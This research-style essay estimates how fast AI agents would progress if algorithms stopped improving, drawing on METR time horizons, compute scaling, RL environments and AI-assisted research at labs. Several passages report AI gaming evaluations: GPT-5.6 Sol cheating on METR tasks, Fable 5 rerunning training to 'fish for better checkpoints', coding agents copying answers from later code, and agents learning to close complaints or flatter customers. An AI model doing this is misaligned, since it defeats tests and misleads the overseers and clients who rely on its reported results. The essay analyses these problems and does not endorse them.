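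Few new hires could do that on their own, so it is a harsh test of a drop-in worker. But Mollick stopped before the launch because he worried the business would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. It still lacked some of the systems it needed to keep going, and he didn't know how well the model would handle sales and marketing. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week.

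## How fast AI would improve if algorithms stopped improving

Better methods, more compute, more data and better scaffolds probably all contributed to the sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has published a breakdown. Researchers have a better estimate for METR's time horizon, which would probably have kept growing at about half its recent pace, or perhaps only a third, if methods had frozen while labs kept adding compute at the usual rate.

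### The growth equation

The estimate starts from the formula *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*), in which the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* and an algorithmic multiplier *A*. Whitfill and colleagues argue that *F* is a power law, which means that a tenfold increase in effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same amount, whatever the starting point. They infer this from history. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in their model only a power law would turn one into the other. With *k* as a constant,

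*Y* = constant × (*A* × *C*)^*k*.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

growth of *Y* = *k* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).

Growth rate here means the yearly increase in a quantity's natural logarithm. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its growth rate is ln 4.5, or 1.50. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, their growth rate is ln 3.5, or 1.25.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *k* is about 0.45. Ten times as much training compute with the same methods would therefore make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. An agent that could manage four-hour tasks would then manage tasks of about eleven hours.

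An algorithmic stall sets the growth of *A* to zero. The share of the old pace that remains is

growth of *C* / (growth of *C* + growth of *A*) = 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.25) ≈ 55%.

The constant *k* cancels out, so the answer depends only on the two growth rates. The growth rate for compute is the middle of a published range of four- to fivefold a year for leading models. To estimate the growth rate for algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth of the time horizon by *k* and subtracted the growth of compute, so their estimate also includes gains from better data.

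Those gains could continue in Douglas's stall. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment with small models, newer data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If data accounted for the same share of the 3.5-fold figure and kept improving at that rate, the time horizon would grow about 84% as fast as before the stall. But the experiment tested the filtering of web text, which is a weak basis for a forecast about agents. The 55% figure is a safer estimate for a stall in which only compute grows.

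### A test with methods held fixed

The equation is useful only if more compute substantially improves a model whose methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The developers trained small and large versions of each with nearly the same methods, so comparing the versions approximates what would happen if algorithms stopped improving and only compute grew.

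If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

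This result favors Bricken and Douglas, because the relationship held over roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute. But the test covered only two model families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The models also predate labs' heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the test doesn't measure how much current models gain from more compute.

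Some flattening remained after the adjustment. If it is real, *k* falls as models grow, and each tenfold increase in compute produces a smaller improvement than the one before. A stall in algorithms would then slow progress more than the simple calculation implies.

### When agents could manage a month's work

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months on the current trend, it would double about every 7.3 months at 55% of that pace. METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours in March 2026. Getting from there to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in spring 2027 if algorithms kept improving, and in spring 2028 if they stopped.

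The result depends on the year the trend starts from. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table applies the 55% to each.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time now | Doubling time in a stall | One-month tasks, no stall | One-month tasks, stall from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 359 days | January 2028 | July 2029 |
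| Since 2023 | 131 days | 240 days | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 163 days | January 2027 | September 2027 |

The steepest trend is also the least certain, because METR had just changed its set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models such as GPT-4 and raised them for newer ones such as GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

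The pace of improvement without better algorithms is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, AI would keep improving at anywhere from 69% down to 29% of its current pace. If the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every four months, AI would then reach one-month tasks between autumn 2027 and January 2030.

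The 55% figure is also hard to apply to the recent trends. With *k* at 0.45, growth of 4.5-fold a year in compute and 3.5-fold a year in algorithms produces a doubling time of about 6.6 months, which is close to the seven-month trend since 2019 but too long to match the 131-day trend since 2023. If compute kept growing at the same rate and *k* didn't change, algorithms must have improved nearly 16-fold a year since 2023. Compute would then account for only 35% of the pace, and the doubling time would lengthen to a little over 12 months if algorithms stopped improving. At that rate, agents would reach one-month tasks in August 2029.

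Whether 7.3 or 12 months is the better estimate depends on why the trend sped up. If new methods permanently made each unit of compute more productive, 7.3 months is about right. If the methods themselves were improving faster, a stall in algorithms would remove that extra speed, and 12 months is better.

All these dates are for a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours in March 2026, which would have to double about seven times to reach a working month. That would take until summer 2028 at one doubling every four months, or until summer 2030, just after Douglas's five-year date, at one every 7.3 months. A stall would therefore affect an employer who wants an 80% success rate much more than the table suggests.

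METR hasn't been able to provide a reliable newer starting point. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The highest figure would put AI past a working month already, but METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

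### Algorithms depend on compute too

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* sets how much more experiments help, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, the growth of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth of *E*. So as long as labs keep adding compute for experiments, algorithms keep improving. For Bricken's supposition to come true, labs would have to stop experimenting or run out of ideas worth testing.

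A lab that stopped looking for new methods could move most of its experiment compute into training. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only about a tenth of a lab's research compute goes into training, and most of the rest into experiments. Moving all of it into training would give a one-off tenfold increase in training compute. With *k* at 0.45, that would lengthen the time horizon by about one and a half doublings. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a lab would still need some experiments to check data and find faults in large training runs. It could still make up for much of the progress lost in the first year of a stall.

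Whitfill and colleagues focus more on what happens if compute grows more slowly. In their model, slower compute growth reduces both terms in the growth equation, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. They used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, agents would manage one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because agents reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

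If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results suggests, the delays get much longer. For one-week tasks, the delay rises from two years to seven.

The 2029 date assumes no slowdown in compute growth and extends the trend from 2018 to 2025, which models have since outpaced. Bricken and Douglas discussed a stall in algorithms, but the forecast points to a compute slowdown as another risk to automation by 2030. An algorithmic stall would remove one source of progress, while a compute slowdown would weaken both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

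That conclusion assumes that compute is what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on researchers too, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI. If the number of researchers kept growing while the growth of compute halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45%, only slightly less than in the main model. But OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could make a much bigger difference, which the main model rules out by assumption.

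### Evidence from office tasks

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to separate the effects of compute and algorithms on office work. He recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks from their own fields, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, that took 26 minutes on average. He randomly assigned each person either to use one of 13 language models or to work without AI. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work, or $30 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

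People with access to any of the models earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, because they worked faster. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

To split that gain between compute and algorithms, Merali first compared models by training compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time. Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year, so it accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the annual gain of 8.3. He attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms. His abstract and results attribute 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms, but his discussion gives 58% and 42%, which match the 4.8 and 3.5 points.

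The split is close to the 55% from the growth equation, but it is much weaker evidence than the match suggests. The compute estimate isn't statistically significant (*p* is about 0.3), so the data are compatible with compute having had no effect on speed. Merali didn't measure the algorithmic share directly but calculated it by subtracting compute's share from the total. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so some of the improvement he attributes to compute may have come from better methods.

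The study also measured assisted workers, who used a chatbot with limited access to tools. The yearly gain was 10.7% for analysis and writing. For tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a project chart and emailing it, the gain was 4.8% and not statistically significant. At 8.3% a year, the time people need to finish a task would halve in about eight years. If only the part of the gain that came from compute continued, halving would take a little over 14 years. Both are far slower than the time horizon's doubling, which shows that how fast people work with help tells us little about replacing them.

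Merali's results on quality are more relevant to replacement. For the analytical tasks only, he had the same kind of experts grade what the models produced on their own. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the average grade by about half a point out of 7, a statistically significant effect. The best models scored above 6, while people working without AI averaged 3.52. People working with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they made the strongest models' work worse. More compute could therefore bring an AI closer to doing short office tasks alone even when it has little effect on the work of people using AI. As with the speed results, however, some of the improvement may be due to newer methods in the larger models.

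### Where algorithmic gains come from

How likely algorithms are to stall, and how much a stall would slow AI progress, depend partly on whether algorithms improve through many small steps or a few large ones. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, is an unusually complete record of small steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, a 33-fold gain, in 82 steps. On average, each step made training about 4% faster. One of the largest was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's weights. It cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

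METR interviewed two of the most active contestants, who estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. Because no single discovery matters much, progress made this way is more likely to slow gradually as the easy ideas run out than to stop suddenly.

A few changes seem to matter far more at large scale. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

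Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

For example, a hypothetical new design might be twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, with an advantage that grows by half with each tenfold increase in compute. After six such increases, it would be about 23 times as efficient. A researcher who tested only small models would see a modest improvement, while a lab training the largest models would get most of the benefit years after the design's invention.

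So labs could keep gaining from old inventions during a stall by building larger models. The Llama and Qwen test already includes this effect, because it measures how much modern designs gain from compute. But a comparison between today's largest models and an old design can count the same effect as continuing algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues were somewhat reassured that their 3.5-fold estimate agreed with earlier research that compared models across the years. The agreement is less reassuring if part of the earlier estimate came from the transformer becoming more valuable as models grew.

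The dependence on scale also supports the assumption that research needs compute. If small experiments can't show which ideas will matter in large models, a lab has to run large experiments to find out.

### Was the faster trend since 2024 a gain in method?

The time horizon began to grow faster at about the time labs started using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of ability. On three, separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models fit the data best, and the trend for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

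Larger training runs don't seem to have been the main cause of the acceleration. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the year's large improvements in mathematics and science had come largely without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that researchers had more clever techniques still to discover. Their finding is also a reason to prefer the longer estimate of the doubling time without algorithmic progress, about 12 months, since freezing methods in 2023 would have prevented most of the acceleration.

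But the reasoning models also used more compute. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so its data can't separate their effects. Once labs had a method that worked, they could improve the models by running it with more compute, which they could still do if algorithms stopped improving.

At first, scaling up RL took little extra compute. If RL takes up 1% of the compute in a training run, a lab can do ten times as much for 9% more compute overall. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget. Some of the speed of progress since 2024 may therefore have come from a one-off chance to scale RL from a small base, and that speed could fade even if nothing went wrong with research.

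The effect of a stall therefore depends heavily on when it begins. If labs had found no new methods after 2023, they would have had better chatbots but perhaps not useful agents. Douglas and Bricken made their claim in May 2025, when RL for reasoning already existed, so they could count on all the gains from scaling it up. Someone making the same claim today could also count on the methods labs have found since.

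### Is a stall in sight?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

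METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's staff using AI in their research. If so, the company would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better successors to themselves.)

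These findings are hard to reconcile with a model in which compute alone limits algorithmic progress. If AI can double the pace by doing researchers' work, a shortage of labour must also have been slowing research. But Anthropic may also have given its experiments more compute, which the finding about training compute doesn't rule out.

Suppose compute used to provide 55% of Anthropic's progress and still contributes the same amount, while the overall pace has risen 1.9 times. If algorithms stopped improving now, progress would continue at about 29% of its current pace. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, it would continue at between 42% and 18%. The stalled pace would be the same as before, but the drop would be larger because progress is now faster. These percentages are rough because they assume the benchmark index rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon.

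There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling itself. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment. METR warned that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

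People without access to the internal results could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. He adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found fast progress in METR's tests of public models, and found that it was becoming harder to measure. AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary research work. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI could handle reliably inside OpenAI grew much less between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

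Nobody has shown that AI can keep research going without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

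Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have been copied from methods the model already knew. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). A lab that trusted the write-ups would have adopted methods that did little.

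Newer models still fell short, although they had probably read about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out the idea as well as in having it.

Agents have also done badly at deciding how to investigate a research question. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to investigate questions from two unpublished papers. The original researchers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents handled the programming and ran hundreds of experiments but kept working on unpromising ideas. Neither spent half of its budget.

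The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, and people still choose the ideas and decide which results to believe. In the NanoGPT contest, the best agents that METR tested made improvements of only 1% and 1.5% to a program that people had already refined many times. An assistant that quickly runs the experiments people choose can make algorithms improve faster long before it can replace those people. OpenAI's figures suggest something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, as staff used the company's coding agent more and had more compute available.

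Algorithms appear to be improving faster now than when Douglas and Bricken imagined them stopping. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that some obstacles may be impossible to recognise until they start to hold back progress. METR's assessment also extends only to the autumn of 2027, so a stall could still begin in the two and a half years between then and Douglas's later date.

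## Whether training data for each job can replace better algorithms

If methods stopped improving, the forecast would depend on Douglas's condition that labs have enough of the right data. For most office jobs, that data doesn't yet exist in a form a model can practise on. Somebody has to make it, and the cost depends on how much practice a model needs and how well its skills carry over to work it hasn't practised.

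### How an office task becomes practice

To turn an expense claim into a training task, an expert writes the request, such as filing the costs of a business trip, and collects the receipts and the company's rules. The task should be hard enough that the model often fails, but still possible. To check this, a second person may try it without seeing the answer.

Engineers then build a copy of the expense software and fill it with invented employees and past claims. They use a copy because thousands of agents can't practise in a firm's real accounts, and because they can reset it after every attempt. Barber and Denain found that one copy of a program might support hundreds of tasks. The quality of these copies varies a lot. A lab researcher told them that many sellers have AI quickly build a buggy imitation of a website, and that these imitations are useless for training.

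The next step is to write the scoring rule. A program might check that the claim has the right total, the hotel is in the right category and nothing else in the records has changed. If the result includes writing, such as a note explaining an unusual cost, another language model can grade it against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

The model then attempts the task many times, say 64. In a common method, the training software works out

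advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group.

If four of the 64 attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.0625. Each success has an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failures slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Labs therefore want tasks of varying difficulty, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

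### What labs have bought

Labs build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist start-ups and from data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which can quickly find professionals to write tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, even 500 copies would cost only $10 million. Labs reuse the copies for later models.

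Investors expect the market to grow. Fleet, a two-year-old start-up that sells copies of popular programs for training AI, reached a valuation of $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. But estimates of what labs spend differ widely. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic actually paid sellers of coding and computer-use environments tens of millions of dollars a year, and projected that labs' total spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

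Either figure is small compared with the cost of compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), though that includes the cost of running Claude for customers. A billion dollars would pay for only about two programmes like the hypothetical $470 million accounting programme described earlier. If data on every office job is as obviously worth buying as Douglas thinks, labs have been slow to buy it.

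Douglas told Patel in May 2025 that labs were still putting more money into compute than into people's time, and that the balance would change. But Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that someone has to check that they aren't using a language model to write the tasks. Several called keeping quality up at larger scale the main bottleneck, which money alone may not fix quickly.

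Raw records of office work are much cheaper than custom-made RL tasks. Futurism's *Whale Fall* describes SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down and sell their old Slack messages, emails and code. It had processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered a little over $1 million. That is roughly $10,000 per company, enough to buy 5 to 50 custom-made tasks. The low price makes sense because an archive shows what people did but not whether they did it well, and these companies had failed.

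OpenAI also worked with Handshake to ask contractors for real work they had produced in past or current jobs, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026). The stated purpose was to test models. A task with a good scoring rule can be used for testing or training, but a lab that trains on its test tasks can no longer trust the test results.

### Recording people at work

Douglas's more ambitious idea was to pre-train on recordings of office work, and Meta tried something like it with its own staff. In April 2026 Reuters saw internal memos about a tool that would record US employees' clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements, and occasionally capture their screens (reported in iTnews as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*). Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers because they struggled with tasks such as using drop-down menus.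 Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and learn from the moments when people had to step in.

Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. In late June an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recordings, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the tool off within hours. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that Meta describes the shutdown as a suspension and would make any revived version optional. A manager said in July that Meta's latest models hadn't used the data, while Bosworth told staff the data had been more useful than expected.

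Bricken had assumed that data on office tasks would be easy to collect. Meta had to stop collecting it after about two months, even though it owned the computers, employed the people and built the models. A bank or law firm would have more to lose because its employees' screens show clients' confidential information. But Meta failed on consent and security, so a lab that paid volunteers and protected their data might do better.

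One company's recordings would also be small compared with the data used for pre-training. If an office worker reads and writes 2,000 words an hour, 10,000 employees would produce about 40 billion words in a 2,000-hour year. Leading models train on at least 10 trillion tokens, and matching that would take a year of recordings from about 2.5 million employees. A lab may not need that much, because a record of someone closing the books is far more relevant to accounting than most web pages. Recordings also capture clicks and screen layouts, which a word count leaves out.

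### What more practice buys

Once a lab has the tasks, it has to decide how much compute to spend on them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how a model's results change as RL continues. Most of the experiments trained a small model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

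*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the share of new problems the model solves at the start, *R* is the share it solves after RL with compute *C*, and *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches. *C*_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint therefore adds 41 percentage points of the possible gain, and the second adds 8.

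When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 processor-hours, it closely matched the second half. But the ceiling depended on the method. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and some formulas for updating the weights led to higher ceilings than others. If algorithms stopped improving, the ceiling would stay the same for a given model and set of tasks. Labs could still raise it with a larger model, as Khatri and colleagues did, and might also raise it by adding new tasks, as Douglas proposed. The curve can't show how much new tasks would help, because it assumes the training data stays the same.

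*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Toby Ord, October 2025) is more pessimistic. It concludes from OpenAI's published charts that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model think for 100 times as long. OpenAI's o1 model went from about 33% to 66% on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 100 times as much RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

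Such increases were cheap only while RL was a small part of the cost of training. A chart from xAI suggested that RL for Grok 4 already used as much compute as pre-training by July 2025, and Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase at the other leading labs. After that, he thought, most progress would have to come from running models for longer on each query, which adds to the cost of every use.

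Ord based his estimate on a few charts, mainly for one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the first chart. AI has improved enormously since, but labs have also changed their methods, so the improvement doesn't refute his claim about adding compute alone. His figures also allow for more progress than his conclusion suggests. If RL compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the recent rate for training compute as a whole, it would grow about a thousandfold between his essay and May 2030. That would take a model three-quarters of the way from 20% to 80% on a test like AIME. But he estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase, which would take about nine years at the same rate.

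Both analyses track a skill that labs were already training heavily. A model new to payroll or claims handling might improve quickly at first with training. But employers need it to be highly accurate, and getting 61% of payslips right would not be good enough.

A lab also can't assume that the scaling curve for mathematics predicts the cost of training a model to do payroll. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that there is no scaling law for arbitrary RL environments, partly because the data changes as the model learns. For an unfamiliar job, the lab would have to run the training to find out the cost.

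### Why long tasks teach less

Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) an agent might write 500,000 tokens and then receive a single pass-or-fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

Long tasks make this worse because they use more tokens and succeed less often. Suppose each step takes 5,000 tokens at $15 per million, and one mistake ruins the whole task.

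| Steps in the task | Success rate per step | Success rate for the task | Compute cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | $1.25 |
| 50 | 95% | 7.7% | $49 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | $1,270 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | $20 |

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, a 100-step task takes about a thousand times as much compute per success as a 10-step task. If a lab makes 64 attempts at the 100-step task, there is a two-in-three chance that all of them fail and the compute is wasted. This calculation overstates the difficulty for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, as good ones often do.

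The last row shows why Douglas cares about pre-training on office work. If recordings made each step a little more reliable before RL began, the model would need about one-sixtieth as many attempts for each success. Bricken answered that a model could practice the hard parts separately, as people do. For example, a lab could start an agent halfway through a month-end close, with the easy entries already in place. It could also pay experts to score intermediate steps. Douglas said labs choose between spending on people's time and spending on compute, and that the choice varies by task.

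Karpathy has invested in Prime Intellect, a company that hosts RL environments. In a post quoted in Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), he called himself "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". If he is right, today's collections of tasks would be most useful to a lab with a better learning algorithm, and no lab would get one if algorithms stopped improving.

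### Whether skills carry over

How many environments a lab needs depends mostly on how well training transfers to new systems. If practice on a varied sample of payroll systems prepares a model for any employer's payroll, and the same holds for other office work, a lab might manage with 5,000 environments of 200 tasks each. At $20,000 per environment, $2,000 per task and $2,400 of training compute per task, this would cost $4.5 billion.

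Suppose instead that the model has to practise in each employer's own set-up, and there are a million employers. At the same prices, this would cost $900 billion. If each task takes a day to write, the lab would also need 800,000 people for a year. The numbers of environments are guesses, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them. Even $900 billion is only about an eighth of what Erdil estimates Americans earn each year in jobs they could do from home, so the savings on wages might justify the cost. Finding and supervising that many competent task writers would be much harder than justifying the cost, and the employers would keep changing their software.

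The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, with about 1.6 million attempts per model. They then tested both models on mathematics, programming, knowledge and planning, and general abilities.

Both models improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests, the same training helped one model and hurt the other. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but not at everything else. Surprisingly, training Qwen only on mathematics raised its success rate on a puzzle task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%.

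Cheng and colleagues explain this by describing the model as having a stock of strategies, with RL changing how often it uses each one. In their comparison of Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, the model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. The model improves on a new task if the task suits the strategies that training favoured, but gets worse if it needs one that training has made rare. By that logic, practice at checking invoices might help with insurance claims, where an agent also compares records with documents, but it might make the model worse at customer service if the model stops asking questions before acting.

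The models were small and the training covered one or two subjects, so this doesn't show what thousands of varied environments would do. Douglas would also expect larger models to do better. He told Patel that small models have separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones increasingly use the same internal concepts across languages. In the CoreCraft experiment, which is closer to what an employer needs, agents trained in one simulated customer-support organisation improved on tests outside it. Together, the results make transfer between similar office tasks plausible, but broad transfer from a few subjects looks unreliable. This suggests that labs could need thousands of environments rather than millions, as long as they cover each main kind of work.

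Training a model to imitate experts may transfer less well than RL. Cheng and colleagues also trained the two models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma did worse on every test outside mathematics, and Qwen did worse on many. The researchers think Qwen's scores fell less because the larger model solved problems in a similar way. Workplace recordings are also examples to imitate, and people don't work the way a language model does. Mixing the recordings into pre-training, as Douglas suggested, would probably cause less damage than a short, narrow round of training at the end.

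### Work that is hard to score

Douglas thought AI was more likely to do Nobel Prize-winning research than to write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel, because research offers more ways to check the work as it proceeds. Plenty of senior office work is closer to the novel, since it is hard to score a strategy paper or an awkward email to a client who is about to leave. The problem arises even in programming. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a task may pass the tests, but that the tests don't show which are better designed.

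A model can also learn to score well without doing what the client wants. Barber and Denain describe coding agents that looked up the answer in later versions of the project they were meant to fix. Suppose two of 64 attempts do a job properly and two others get a passing score through a trick. Training strengthens all four equally, and the trick may be easier to repeat than doing the job. An agent scored on how many customer complaints it closes could learn to close them without solving anything. Asking customers to rate the agent doesn't fully solve this, because people reward flattery. Douglas gave OpenAI's trouble with sycophantic models as an example.

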